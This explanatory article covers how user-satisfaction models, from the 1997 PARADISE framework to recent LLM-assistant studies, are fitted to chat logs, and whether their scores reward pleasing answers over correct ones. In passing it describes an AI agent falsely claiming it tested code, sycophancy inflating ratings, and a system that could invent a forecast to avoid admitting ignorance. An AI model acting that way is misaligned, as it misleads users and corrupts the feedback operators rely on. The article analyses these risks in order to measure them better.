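# Predicting User Satisfaction from Chat Logs to Monitor AI Assistants, and Whether the Score Rewards Pleasing over Correct Answers

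## How PARADISE predicts user satisfaction

User satisfaction prediction estimates from a conversation log how satisfied a person was with the computer system they were using. The operator collects ratings from the users who give them and fits a statistical model that links those ratings to features of the log, such as the length of the conversation, the number of repeated requests or the tone of the user's messages. The model then scores the conversations that nobody rated. The idea dates from 1997, when four researchers at AT&T Labs published PARADISE (PARAdigm for DIalogue System Evaluation), a method for evaluating telephone systems that people talked to. Researchers now use methods derived from it on AI assistants built on large language models. Whether the score rewards correct answers or merely pleasing ones depends a good deal on the model's inputs, and PARADISE is simple enough to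 show this with arithmetic.

A satisfaction model is any model of this kind. Its satisfaction label is the quantity it learns to predict, such as a survey total, a star rating or a thumbs-up, and its predictors are the features it uses to predict that label.

Operators want such models because ratings are scarce. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, followed 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google for nine weeks. The developers pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down in about 120 of about 6,300 conversations (2%), and on 0.6% of single turns. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, got a somewhat higher rate with star ratings on OpenHands, an open-source programming agent. They asked users for one to five stars each time the agent finished a piece of work, and users rated about 5% of interactions. That gave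 1,747 labelled sessions and roughly twenty times as many without a label. Chen and colleagues fitted a model to the labelled sessions, used it to predict the missing ratings, and combined the predictions with the real ratings to compare versions of the agent.

*PARADISE* addresses a different problem, which is how to weigh one strength of a system against another in experiments where every participant fills in a survey. Danieli and Gerbino had earlier compared two telephone agents that gave out train times. Agent A read each detail back and asked for a yes or no. Agent B included the detail in its next question and left the caller to object if it was wrong. Agent A completed more transactions, but its conversations ran about twice as long, and nobody could say which difference mattered more. Walker, Litman and colleagues proposed basing the weights on users' own ratings. Their method measures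 success and effort in each conversation, asks users how satisfied they were, and uses regression to find how strongly each measure goes with satisfaction.

### The answer key and kappa

The method begins with a table of the information the caller and the system must exchange, which Walker and colleagues call an attribute value matrix. Their simplified train task has four attributes: departure city and arrival city (each Milano, Roma, Torino or Trento), morning or evening, and exact departure time (6am, 8am, 6pm or 8pm). The experimenter gives each participant a scenario, such as an evening train from Torino to Milano, which fixes the correct values in advance (Torino, Milano, evening and 8pm). Conversations that end with the same four values count as equally successful, regardless of their length.

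Task success, then, means that the user got what the task required, judged against something other than the user's opinion. PARADISE measures it with kappa, a statistic for agreement that corrects for luck:

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

P(A) is the share of values that match the key. P(E) is the share that would match by chance. Walker and colleagues estimate it by squaring each value's share of all the entries in the keys and adding up the squares. Kappa is 1 when everything matches and 0 when the system does no better than chance. Correcting for chance makes tasks with many possible values comparable with tasks that have only a few.

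In the paper's example, each agent has 100 conversations, which yield 400 values. Agent A gets 318 right, so P(A) is 0.795. P(E) is 0.079, so kappa is (0.795 − 0.079) / (1 − 0.079), or 0.777. Agent B gets 236 right and has a kappa of 0.555. Pooling the four attributes raises both kappas somewhat, according to a footnote in the paper, because P(E) then allows for confusions that rarely happen, such as mistaking a city for a time of day. For the departure city alone, Agent A's kappa is 0.70.

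### Costs, a common scale and the regression

PARADISE weighs task success against dialogue costs, which are things one would want to keep low in a conversation, such as turns, seconds of delay, requests to repeat, and repairs of misunderstandings. In the sample conversation with Agent A, the system mistakes Torino for Trento, and correcting the mistake takes 10 of the 23 utterances. The sample conversation with Agent B has 10 utterances in total, and only half of one counts as repair, because the caller corrects the city and gives the time of day in the same utterance, and PARADISE splits an utterance's cost among the attributes it concerns.

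Repairs run from 0 to 36 in the paper's data and kappa from 0.19 to 1, so their raw weights would say nothing about their relative importance. PARADISE therefore converts each measure to a Z-score, N(x) = (x − mean) / standard deviation, which states how far a conversation lies from the average in units of the usual spread. A conversation of 23 utterances, where the mean is 38.6 and the standard deviation 18.9, has a Z-score of −0.83. The whole model is then a weighted sum:

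Performance = α N(κ) − Σ wᵢ N(cᵢ)

Here the cᵢ are the costs, and α and the wᵢ are the weights to find.

The weights come from the satisfaction survey, which the 1997 paper says can be one question or the mean of several. In the experiments that followed, participants answered eight or nine multiple-choice questions after each call, and the researchers added up the answers. The questions covered whether the system was easy to understand, whether it understood the caller, whether the pace was right, whether the caller would use it regularly, and similar topics, but not whether the train was the right one. Hajdinjak and Mihelič later criticised the choice of satisfaction measure, among other aspects of how the method had been applied. Multiple linear regression then finds the weights that minimise the sum of the squared differences between predicted and reported satisfaction.

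R-squared measures how well the model predicts users' ratings. To calculate it, start with the total squared error from guessing the average rating for everybody. R-squared is the fraction of that error that disappears when the model's predictions replace the average, and it is also called the share of variance explained. At 0 the model is no better than guessing the average, and at 1 it predicts every rating exactly. Because R-squared measures only closeness to the ratings, a model can have a high R-squared even when the ratings are a poor guide to quality.

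### Sixteen imaginary users

Walker and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a hypothetical experiment. Eight users talk to Agent A and eight to Agent B, and each user rates the conversation. The ratings range from 1 to 6. The last column below shows the fitted equation's result for each row, converted back into rating points.

| User | Agent | Satisfaction | Kappa | Utterances | Repairs | Predicted satisfaction |
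|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 1 | 46 | 30 | 1.9 |
| 2 | A | 2 | 1 | 50 | 30 | 1.9 |
| 3 | A | 2 | 1 | 52 | 30 | 1.9 |
| 4 | A | 3 | 1 | 40 | 20 | 3.1 |
| 5 | A | 4 | 1 | 23 | 10 | 4.3 |
| 6 | A | 2 | 1 | 50 | 36 | 1.2 |
| 7 | A | 1 | 0.46 | 75 | 30 | 0.8 |
| 8 | A | 1 | 0.19 | 60 | 30 | 0.2 |
| 9 | B | 6 | 1 | 8 | 0 | 5.5 |
| 10 | B | 5 | 1 | 15 | 1 | 5.3 |
| 11 | B | 6 | 1 | 10 | 0.5 | 5.4 |
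| 12 | B | 5 | 1 | 20 | 3 | 5.1 |
| 13 | B | 1 | 0.19 | 45 | 18 | 1.6 |
| 14 | B | 1 | 0.46 | 50 | 22 | 1.7 |
| 15 | B | 2 | 0.19 | 34 | 18 | 1.6 |
| 16 | B | 2 | 0.46 | 40 | 18 | 2.2 |

A kappa of 0.46 means that two of the four values were right, and 0.19 means one.

A first regression uses all three measures, and only kappa and repairs turn out to be statistically significant. The count of utterances adds little because it nearly duplicates the count of repairs (the correlation between them is 0.91). So Walker and colleagues drop it and fit again:

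Performance = 0.40 N(κ) − 0.78 N(repairs)

These two predictors explain 92% of the variance in satisfaction. The squared distances of the table's sixteen ratings from their mean of 2.75 add up to 51, and their squared distances from the model's predictions add up to about 4. The published weights can be reproduced only if satisfaction is also converted to Z-scores, so the equation's output is in standard deviations. A performance of 0 is an average conversation, and one unit is about 1.8 rating points.

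Agent A's mean kappa of 0.83 is 0.24 standard deviations above the average, and its mean of 27 repairs is 0.69 standard deviations above, so its score is 0.40 × 0.24 − 0.78 × 0.69 = −0.44. Agent B has a mean kappa of only 0.66, which means it more often leaves callers with the wrong information, but it scores higher, at +0.44, because it averages only 10 repairs.

The calculation is correct. Its weights reflect what pleased these users, who minded repairs more than errors. In this equation, ending a conversation with two of four facts wrong lowers predicted satisfaction about as much as adding ten repair utterances. Whether that weighting is sensible depends on how badly taking the wrong train would affect the traveller, which the regression doesn't measure.

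The example only illustrates the method, because its data are invented. Even in those data, the difference between the agents was not significant at the conventional .05 level (p < .07), and Walker and colleagues call it a trend.

The PARADISE paper's most important conclusion for monitoring, also drawn from the example, is that once the weights are known, one can stop collecting ratings and predict satisfaction from the predictors alone. One can also use the weights to score part of a conversation, such as the stretch where the system repairs a misheard city. This assumes that what pleases users over a whole call also pleases them within a part of it, which the paper says needs testing. The paper also warns against applying an equation to other systems or tasks without checking it.

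### ELVIS and TOOT

The real data came from two AT&T systems. ELVIS (Email Voice Interactive System) read people their email over the telephone, and TOOT gave Amtrak train times. Both relied on 1990s speech recognition, which affected the regression results.

Walker, Fromer and Narayanan, in *Learning Optimal Dialogue Strategies*, fitted the 1998 ELVIS equation to 108 conversations. Recognition, the share of the caller's requests that the system correctly understood, had the largest weight, followed by the caller's belief about having completed the task and then elapsed time. The experiment compared two versions of ELVIS, one that led the caller step by step and one that left the caller in charge. The version that led was slower (329 seconds on average against 289) and had practically the same kappa (0.81 against 0.83), but it correctly understood a larger share of callers' requests, and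 they were more satisfied with it (26.6 against 23.7 on a scale up to 33).

The results for TOOT were similar. In *Evaluating Response Strategies in a Web-Based Spoken Dialogue Agent*, Litman, Pan and Walker analysed 48 conversations in 1998 and found that perceived success predicted satisfaction but actual success did not. Callers thought they had succeeded in 39 conversations but had succeeded in 27. A year later, in *Empirically Evaluating an Adaptable Spoken Dialogue System*, Litman and Pan let half of their 20 participants change how TOOT asked questions during a call. Each task had exactly one correct train, and participants wrote down the times they had obtained. Those who could adapt the system found the right train in 80% of conversations, compared with 55% for the rest, and were also more satisfied. Actual success had a substantial weight in this study's regression, but the regression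 did not include perceived success as a competing predictor.

A larger ELVIS experiment, with 73 callers and 219 conversations, appears in Walker, in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection*.

| System | Conversations | Weights on the standardised predictors | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELVIS, 1998 | 108 | recognition 0.47, perceived completion 0.21, elapsed time −0.15 | 38% |
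| TOOT, 1998 | 48 | perceived completion 0.45, with recognition (positive) and interruptions by the caller (negative) of comparable size | 47% |
| TOOT, 1999 | 80 | recognition 0.45, task success 0.33, elapsed time −0.14 | 55% |
| ELVIS, larger experiment | 219 | recognition 0.54, perceived completion 0.27, rejected utterances 0.15, interruptions −0.09 | 39% |

Real callers' ratings were much harder to predict than imaginary ones'. At an R-squared of 38%, the typical error is still about 79% as large as the error from guessing the average rating every time; at 55%, it is about 67%. Such a model is useful for estimating the average rating across several hundred conversations, but not very useful for predicting the rating of a single one. It does seem to predict about as well on new data from the same system. Walker repeatedly fitted the larger ELVIS model to nine tenths of the conversations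 and tested it on the remaining tenth, where it explained 38% of the variance, about the same as in the data used to fit it.

The individual weights need more caution. In the larger ELVIS equation, rejected utterances (the times when the system said it had not understood) have a positive weight, although callers probably did not like them. The recognition score already takes rejections into account, and when two predictors overlap like this, regression can give one of them an odd sign. Small samples also make the weights less reliable. For the 11 TOOT conversations with perfect recognition, Litman and colleagues report an equation with four predictors that explains 87% of the variance, but with so few conversations, that many predictors can fit much of the variance by chance.

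In *Evaluating Spoken Dialogue Agents with PARADISE*, Walker, Litman and colleagues reviewed the ELVIS and TOOT work and acknowledged that their method does not distinguish between giving a wrong solution and giving none, and that they had not studied how either affects satisfaction. This omission bears on whether a satisfaction score rewards pleasing users over answering correctly, because a caller who gets the wrong train, unlike one who gets no train, may not know it and may hang up satisfied.

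### What changes in open-ended chat

In the PARADISE experiments, the experimenters wrote the scenarios and specified the right answers in advance. People who use a chat assistant bring their own tasks, such as shortening an essay, asking about a rash or fixing a program that crashes. Nobody has specified the right answers to these, and for many requests no finite table could list them all. Walker and colleagues noted in a footnote that outside a controlled experiment, deciding whether a user accomplished the task typically takes a subjective judgement. Typed chat also has no speech recogniser, so the strongest predictor in most of the early equations, speech recognition performance, is unavailable.

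Researchers still use PARADISE's general method. Chen and colleagues predict OpenHands ratings from 15 features, including the number of messages the user sent, signs that the agent ignored an instruction, and whether it pushed finished code to the repository. In 2026, researchers applied PARADISE itself to GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant. But the missing predictors need a substitute, and a common choice is sentiment, the positive or negative feeling that a classifier or language model detects in a user's messages. Nam and colleagues had a language model rate each user message after the first on a five-point scale from extremely negative to extremely positive, on the theory that a follow-up message reflects the user's opinion of the previous answer.

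The 1997 equation had a separate term for correctness, kappa, weighted by how much users cared about it. If the system gave a caller the wrong train, kappa fell and so did the score, even if the caller never noticed. Without the answer key needed to compute kappa, a wrong answer can lower the score only if it leaves some trace in the conversation, usually because the user noticed and complained, asked again or gave up.

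Correctness here means that an answer is true, or does what the user asked, as judged by a key, a test or a qualified grader. Honesty means that the assistant doesn't mislead the user about what it knows, what it did or what it doubts. An assistant can be honestly mistaken, and it can also deliver working code but falsely report having tested it. This complicates ratings. In the sample screen that Chen and colleagues print, the agent's closing message describes the new program as thoroughly tested and ready for production, and the request for a star rating appears directly below. A user who responds at that moment may be rating the message rather than the program. Sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or sound advice, could also raise ratings in this way.

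A predicted satisfaction score can therefore mislead in two ways. Prediction error is the difference between the satisfaction the model predicts and the satisfaction the user reports. User 11 in the table gave a 6 where the model predicts 5.4, an error of 0.6. The validity gap is the difference between reported satisfaction and the quality it is meant to represent, here correctness and honesty. Nam and colleagues point out that a user can be frustrated by a correct answer or satisfied with a plausible one that is subtly wrong. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026) treats PARADISE as its closest precedent but predicts purchases instead of satisfaction. It compares the general problem to clinical trials in which a treatment improved a biomarker while patients did worse.

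More ratings and better predictors reduce prediction error but not the validity gap, because even a model that predicted every rating perfectly would reproduce the ratings of misled users. Detecting the gap requires the satisfied-but-wrong rate, which is the share of all answers that are incorrect but still leave the user satisfied. This rate can't be calculated from ratings alone. It is zero among the sixteen imaginary users because all six who got wrong information noticed and gave a 1 or a 2.

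## Choosing what counts as satisfaction

A satisfaction model learns to reproduce the labels it is trained on, so flaws in the labels carry over into its scores. Operators of AI assistants commonly choose from five kinds of label. Users provide three of them (survey answers, star ratings, and thumbs up or down), but they seldom do so. The other two, sentiment scores and language model ratings, are available for many more conversations, but they are guesses, based on the text, at what the user would have said.

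| Satisfaction label | Who supplies it | What it captures | How often it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey total | The user, after the conversation | Opinions on several aspects of the system, added up | Rarely in an experiment, usually in everyday use |
| Star rating | The user, when asked | One overall opinion, on the user's own scale | About 95% of OpenHands interactions |
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | The user, unprompted | Approval or disapproval of one answer | 99.4% of turns in Google's coding assistant |
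| Sentiment of the next message | A classifier or language model | Feeling that the user put into words | A third of Google's conversations have no next message, and nine in ten follow-up messages are neutral |
| Reading of the whole conversation | A language model | The model's estimate of the user's satisfaction | Never |

### Surveys, stars and thumbs

The PARADISE survey takes users the most effort to complete. Hajdinjak and Mihelič's *The PARADISE Evaluation Framework* includes a version with eight questions. Each answer earns one to five points, so the total ranges from 8 to 40.

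In 2000 Hone and Graham objected that the questions rested on neither theory nor sound empirical research. They also argued that adding up the answers is meaningless without evidence that all the questions measure the same thing. For example, a caller who finds everything mediocre and gives eight 3s scores 24, the same as a caller who loves the voice and the pace but can't find any messages, and gives four 5s and four 1s. Using a total requires checking, at a minimum, that people who score one question high tend to score the others high.

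Hajdinjak and Mihelič showed how much the choice of label matters. They ran two experiments with a telephone weather service in which a hidden person did the speech recognition. In the second, with 68 users, the regression explained 26% of the variance in the eight-item total. For the same callers and conversations, they then totaled only the four items they thought reflected how the system handled the dialogue, and the regression explained 46%. The weight on kappa, the measure of correct information, roughly doubled, from 0.18 to 0.35. The exact weights are fragile, because nearly all the information was correct (the mean kappa was 0.98) and the researchers had removed outliers first.

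A single star rating avoids adding up unlike things, but it hides the reasons for the score. It also depends on the person giving it. In *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) analysed 6,474 answers from AI assistants that 90 users had rated from 1 to 5 while planning recipes, gifts, trips and courses of study. One prediction method simply reused a rating that the same user had given in another kind of task. Its correlation with the actual ratings was 0.33, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. No language model that read the conversation without knowing the user did better than 0.21. A star rating therefore partly reflects the rater's habits, and the average can change when different people rate the same assistant.

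Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are less detailed than star ratings, but in Google's assistant each one applies to a particular answer, which makes it easier to find what went wrong. Nam and colleagues think these ratings are scarce because developers are reluctant to interrupt their work. The few people who answer any request for a rating may also differ from the majority who ignore it.

### Reading feeling from the next message

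Nam and colleagues used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash to rate the feeling in developers' follow-up messages. Developers often paste in error messages, which the model tended to mistake for anger. So whenever the model rated a message as negative, they used a second prompt to separate the developer's own words from the pasted text, and had the model rate only the developer's words. They converted the ratings to numbers from −1 to 1 and averaged them over the conversation.

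This covers far more messages than thumbs do, but the model rated 75% of all user messages neutral, about 7% negative and 1% positive. It did not rate the rest, which were opening messages. Two of the researchers checked the ratings by labelling 50 messages from each category by hand, using the surrounding conversation as context. The model's label matched theirs for 85% of negative messages, 75% of neutral ones and 69% of positive ones. If the neutral figure holds for the whole log, the model missed some feeling in a quarter of the neutral messages. Those would make up 19% of all messages, more than twice the 8% it rated positive or negative.

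The check also compares the model with two researchers, not with the developers who wrote the messages. The model could be compared with the developers' own ratings on only 32 messages, those where it detected some sentiment and the developer had given a thumbs up or down. The two signals agreed more often than chance would explain (p < 0.01), but 32 messages are too few to show how reliably. Developers with more negative sentiment scores were slightly less likely to return in the following four weeks (a correlation of 0.15).

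*Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) used better evidence of what users felt, drawing on 107 English conversations in which ChatGPT users had marked the answers that dissatisfied them. Of 824 user messages, 17.8% came straight after such an answer, and the researchers tested how well different methods could identify these messages from the text. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of flagged messages that did follow a dissatisfying answer, averaged over strict and loose thresholds. Random guessing scores 17.8% and perfect detection 100%. GPT-5.1 scored about 26%, and the best method about 33%. A small model that saw only the assistant's answer, and not the user's reaction to it, scored 32%.

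The task is hard partly because dissatisfied people often just give another instruction. One user asked for an Instagram profile text for a watch shop and replied to the result with only "SHORTER". Also showing GPT-5.1 the assistant's answer lowered its score to about 20%, apparently because it mistook ordinary changes of subject for dissatisfaction. Comparing a message with the same user's previous one helped some methods and raised one outlier detector's score from 20% to 33%, so a sudden change in how someone writes may reveal more than the message alone.

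These figures are uncertain because they come from only 107 conversations, and they aren't directly comparable with Google's 75% match, which is a different measure. The gap between the two studies still makes sense, because researchers and a language model can agree about the feeling in a text while both miss displeasure that the user never wrote down.

The largest known use of follow-up messages to measure satisfaction is at OpenAI. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) classified a representative sample of consumer conversations, part of an analysis that covered 1.5 million conversations according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. One of their classifiers labels each interaction good, bad or unknown based on the user's follow-up message. Solveo's summary of the paper, *How People Actually Use ChatGPT?*, reports that good interactions outnumbered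 bad ones by about three to one in late 2024 and by more than four to one in July 2025. The ratio of good to bad was over 7 for self-expression, 2.7 for technical help and 1.7 for multimedia.

The ratio probably reflects how easily users can detect a failure as well as how often failures happen. Users who ask for help repairing a computer soon find out whether it worked, but they have no such test for a conversation about a bad day. ChatGPT may also be better at discussing a bad day than at repairing a computer.

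The validation of this classifier is weak. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a critique of the paper's methods, notes that the validation used 149 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs, and that human annotators agreed on interaction quality with a kappa of only 0.13. If two annotators would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.13 means they agreed about 57% of the time. With so much disagreement, there is hardly a right answer for the classifier to match. In the classifier's favour, requests for information and advice score higher than other messages in both its ratings and direct user feedback, according to a passage of the paper quoted by National Review.

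### What thanks and complaints mean

Even perfect sentiment detection would not show what the user's feeling was about. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), which sorts messages to ChatGPT by type, describes short thanks as a way of maintaining a relationship, often at the end of a successful exchange. "Thank you and have a great day!" is mostly a goodbye, which polite people also say after bad service.

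Users may also say thanks out of relief. Someone who is told that a rash is harmless will be grateful even if the answer is wrong. Others say thanks because the assistant agreed with them, as when they ask who was right in a family quarrel and it takes their side. Experiments on flattery examine this situation. Some users also say what happened, like the developer at Google who wrote "Thanks, that fixed the build error". An operator would do well to count such messages separately, since they are evidence that something worked.

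Complaints are no easier to interpret. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* gives "but my friend got a 84/100 so i think u r wrong" as an example of frustration. The friend's mark is some evidence that the assistant was wrong, but the assistant may have been right. Another user insists that the answer is A and promises to ask again. Users also complain about correct but unwelcome answers, such as when a tenant learns that the landlord may keep the deposit or a programmer learns that the bug is in their own code. A classifier that detected all this annoyance perfectly would record these cases as failures by the assistant. If the assistant told these users what they wanted to hear, some would thank it instead of complaining, and the score would rise.

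### Users who say nothing

Most users leave neither thanks nor a complaint, and how the operator counts them can matter more than the classifier's accuracy. Suppose that of 1,000 conversations, 80 end in thanks, 50 in a complaint and 870 in neither. If the operator counts the 870 as satisfied, the satisfaction rate is (80 + 870) / 1,000 = 95%. If the operator leaves them out, it is 80 / 130, or about 62%. If the operator counts them as dissatisfied, it is 80 / 1,000 = 8%.

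If we take thanks and complaints at face value, the true satisfaction rate in this example is (80 + 870s) / 1,000, where s is the share of silent users who were satisfied. The 95% figure assumes that s is 1, but there is no particular reason to believe that. Leaving out the silent users assumes that they are satisfied at the same rate as users who speak up, 62%, and there is no particular reason to believe that either.

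The satisfaction rate can vary even more in real logs. In Google's logs, counting neutral follow-up messages as satisfied gives a rate of about 92%, while excluding them gives about 13%. OpenAI's ratio of four good interactions to one bad gives 80%, excluding unknowns. The gap between 13% and 80% probably reflects differences in what each classifier counts as positive, and in who used the assistant and for what, more than the quality of the answers.

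Silence can also make satisfaction appear to rise over time, because a cook who gives up may close the window without comment, just like one who got the right recipe. Suppose half of the 50 people who complained leave silently instead. There are now 25 complaints and 895 silent conversations. Although nobody got a better answer, measured satisfaction rises from 95% to 97.5% if silence counts as satisfied, and from 62% to 76% if it is left out.

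The best remedy is to ask some of the silent users. If the operator picks 100 of their conversations at random and 70 of the users say they were satisfied, s is about 0.7 and overall satisfaction is (80 + 0.7 × 870) / 1,000, or 69%, plus or minus about eight points of sampling error. Some people won't answer, so the estimate is still uncertain, but much less so than a range from 8% to 95%. An operator who can't ask should publish the three counts instead of a single percentage.

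### Language models as judges of satisfaction

A language model that reads the whole conversation seems to remove the problem of users who never react, because it scores their conversations too. In 2024, Lin, Neville and colleagues at Microsoft argued in *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models* that older models based on hand-chosen features or numerical representations of text fell short because people show satisfaction with ChatGPT, Bing Copilot or a customer service bot in many different ways. In their method, SPUR, a language model works out a scoring rubric from a few example conversations and then applies it to others.

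High agreement between a model judge and human reviewers doesn't directly show how users felt. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding*, sampled 378 programming conversations from public logs and used a DeepSeek model to score the assistant's responses from 1 to 5. Human reviewers' results matched the model's in over 87% of cases. But the reviewers weren't the users. They worked from the text, where they took thanks as a sign of satisfaction and often took words such as "no" or "don't" as signs of dissatisfaction. The scoring criteria came from WildBench, a benchmark of answer quality. The 87% therefore shows only that the reviewers and the model gave similar results based on similar clues. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure could miss people who abandoned the conversation.

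They also had student annotators score 112 whole conversations, giving extra weight to how each one ended. The older OpenAI models GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o tended to rate satisfaction higher than the students did, and SPUR's scores were also biased on these data.

Wang and colleagues compared judges with the users' own ratings and found much weaker agreement. They tried several sets of instructions on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, including a rubric in the style of SPUR. The correlations with users' ratings ranged from 0.13 to 0.21, and even the highest corresponds to only about 4% of the variance. Then they gave the same model a summary of each user's past ratings in other kinds of tasks. The summary covered the user's average score, what had separated a 3 from a 4, and which format the user preferred. After they adjusted the model's scores to match each user's usual spread, the correlation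 rose to 0.36, or 13% of the variance.

Judges were also poor at finding individual failures. Wang and colleagues counted a rating of 3 or below as dissatisfied and measured detection with F1, which is high only when a method finds most of the dissatisfied turns and raises few false alarms. The best judge without the summary scored 0.30 out of 1, and the judge with it scored 0.37.

A stronger judge helps somewhat. With the same kind of summary, GPT-5.4-mini reached a correlation of 0.42 on a subset of 20 users. The participants were mostly students writing in Chinese, so the numbers may differ for other users. But the gain from knowing the user suggests that much of the information needed to predict satisfaction isn't in the conversation. The summary also requires past ratings, which most users of a deployed assistant have never given.

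A language model's satisfaction score may also reflect its own assessment of the answer. If the model gives a conversation a 2 because the advice was wrong, even though the user was cheerful, the score becomes a worse estimate of satisfaction and a better estimate of correctness. An operator looking for users who are satisfied with wrong answers needs separate scores for satisfaction and correctness, and should ask for each in its own prompt.

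### When sentiment is both label and predictor

Sentiment is easy to measure, so an analyst might use it both as the label and as a predictor. If the label is the sentiment of the user's last message and one predictor is the average sentiment of all the user's messages, the predictor contains the label. In a conversation with two user messages, the label makes up half of the predictor. R-squared will be high because of this overlap, so it will be very weak evidence that the model can predict satisfaction.

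Leaving the last message out of the average removes the overlap but not the shared errors. A classifier that misclassifies a terse writer as annoyed will repeat the error across that person's messages, so the predictor and the label will match because both are wrong in the same way. The same can happen when one language model both extracts the predictors and rates the conversation.

Conversation length can predict dissatisfaction partly because of how dissatisfaction is measured. Nam and colleagues found that conversations with negative sentiment averaged about 10 turns, against 6 for positive and 4 for neutral ones, and they suggest length as a sign that a user is struggling. It may well be, but every follow-up message also gives the classifier another chance to find something negative. If 8% of follow-ups were classified as negative purely at random, about 22% of conversations with three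 follow-ups would contain at least one, and about 53% of those with nine. Length would then predict negative sentiment even if nobody minded a long conversation. Zhang and colleagues report that satisfaction fell as conversations grew longer and shifted to bug-fixing. Their reviewers counted a user's pointing out an error as a sign of dissatisfaction, so part of that relation comes from the definition.

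Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by taking the label from a different source than the predictors. A language model proposed candidate features from an example conversation, but the label was a star rating that users assigned independently of the software that computed the features. Star ratings have their own faults, but with them as the label, sentiment can be one predictor among several, and the regression can show how much weight it deserves.

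## Choosing predictors and replacing the missing answer key

Once an operator has chosen a satisfaction label, it needs predictors. An assistant's log contains many possible predictors, such as the number of messages, the delay before each reply and whether the user copied the answer. But it rarely contains a check of the answer against an answer key, which is the predictor PARADISE started with.

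Nearly every logged behaviour can accompany satisfaction or its opposite:

| Predictor | Why it may go with satisfaction | Why it may go with dissatisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Many turns | The user is interested, or the task is large | The assistant keeps failing |
| Long user messages | The user is giving careful instructions | The user is explaining the request again |
| Long delay before a reply | The assistant is doing more work | The user has to wait |
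| Rephrased request | The user wants a second version of a good answer | The assistant misunderstood |
| Correction | The user is polishing a draft that is nearly right | The answer was wrong |
| Abandonment | The user has what they came for | The user gave up |
| Return visit | The assistant was useful last time | Last time's fix didn't hold, or an employer requires the tool |
| Positive sentiment | The answer helped | The user is being polite to an assistant that failed |
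| Copying text | The user is going to use the answer | The user is going to check it elsewhere |
| Committing code | The user accepts the code | The user is saving unfinished work before trying to repair it |

A linear regression gives each predictor a single weight, which averages its effect across different kinds of conversation. Suppose extra turns please people who are brainstorming and annoy people who are fixing a printer. If the log contains equal numbers of both, the weight on turns may be near zero, and the analyst will drop a predictor that affected both groups' satisfaction. If more people need help with printers the next month, the model will miss their annoyance.

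### Separating useful turns from wasted ones

One remedy is to split an ambiguous predictor into parts with clearer meanings. Meng, Yue and Glass (2020), in *Predicting User Engagement Status for Online Evaluation of Intelligent Assistants*, objected to PARADISE counting turns against an assistant, because some requests need several turns. Their annotators sorted user messages from 4,000 conversations with four assistants into four classes. In a fulfilment, the assistant does what the user asked. In a continuation, it understands but needs more information. In a reformulation, it misunderstands and the user tries again. In an abandonment, the user drops the request.

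Continuations made up 29% of messages to a restaurant-search service but 2% of messages to Google Home, a voice-controlled household device. Counting only reformulations, rather than all turns, avoids penalising the restaurant service for asking which part of town the caller wants.

The classes can also correct a misleading sentiment score. One caller asked the restaurant service for a postcode, got a description of the restaurant instead, asked again, got the same description and said "Thank you good bye". A sentiment classifier might well rate this caller as happy, but the annotators recorded a reformulation and an abandonment.

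Meng and colleagues then trained classifiers to assign the four classes. Their best neural network had an F1 of 0.42 with only the user's message as input, 0.58 with the assistant's reply added, and 0.67 with the user's next message added as well. The next message therefore improves classification, but the last request in a conversation often has no message after it.

A conversation can also be long because the task is large. *Automatic Evaluation*, by Hastie, Prasad and Walker, used a regression tree to predict satisfaction in 1,242 calls to eight experimental travel-booking systems in 2001. The tree sorts calls by a series of yes-or-no questions, so it can treat length differently in different circumstances. In one part of the tree, long calls had lower predicted satisfaction only if they did not involve arranging a hotel or a car.

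An early ELVIS experiment shows that a predictor's weight doesn't determine which version users will prefer. *Evaluating Competing Agent Strategies for a Voice Email Agent*, by Walker, Hindle and colleagues, analysed 36 conversations and found weights of −0.32 for the number of user turns and 0.63 for speech recognition. The version that led callers step by step needed more turns (21.9 on average against 15.3), but it had the higher predicted performance because its speech recognition was better. Callers were more likely to find the other version too slow, despite its fewer turns. Walker and colleagues suggest that the small steps kept callers busy, which made the pace seem faster.

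Interruptions are similarly ambiguous. They lowered satisfaction with TOOT, and the transcripts suggest this was because callers sometimes cut off the prompts that would have told them what the system had misheard. In *PARADISE-style Evaluation of a Human-Human Library Corpus*, Passonneau, Alvarado and colleagues found that overlapping speech outside the business part of a call also helped predict satisfaction with human librarians, but they interpreted it as rapport. The nearest equivalent in typed chat is pressing the stop button while an answer appears, which can mean that the user has seen enough or that the answer has gone wrong.

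Some predictors lower a system's score for being honest. In the first of Hajdinjak and Mihelič's weather-service experiments, with 76 users, the strongest predictor of satisfaction was the number of times the system said it had no data on what the caller wanted, with a weight of −0.69. A system that invented a forecast would have avoided this penalty. In the second experiment, a new dialogue manager steered callers towards information the service did have, and the number of no-data replies no longer predicted satisfaction. The two groups of callers differed, so the new dialogue manager may not fully explain the change, but the result suggests that an assistant can admit ignorance without annoying people if it also offers something useful.

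### Predicting satisfaction from the shape of a conversation

*Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs* (Gooding and Grefenstette, 2025) tests how well a model can predict user satisfaction without reading the words directly. It uses about 2,100 conversations between recruited participants and an AI assistant, averaging 8.7 turns each. Participants stated their goal and rated their satisfaction on a five-point scale.

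The researchers converted each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. From the embeddings and timestamps they calculated features such as how far each reply was from the request, how much the assistant repeated itself, how sharply the topic changed and the length of the gaps between turns. They called these signals TRACE and trained a random forest on them to predict the ratings. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees.

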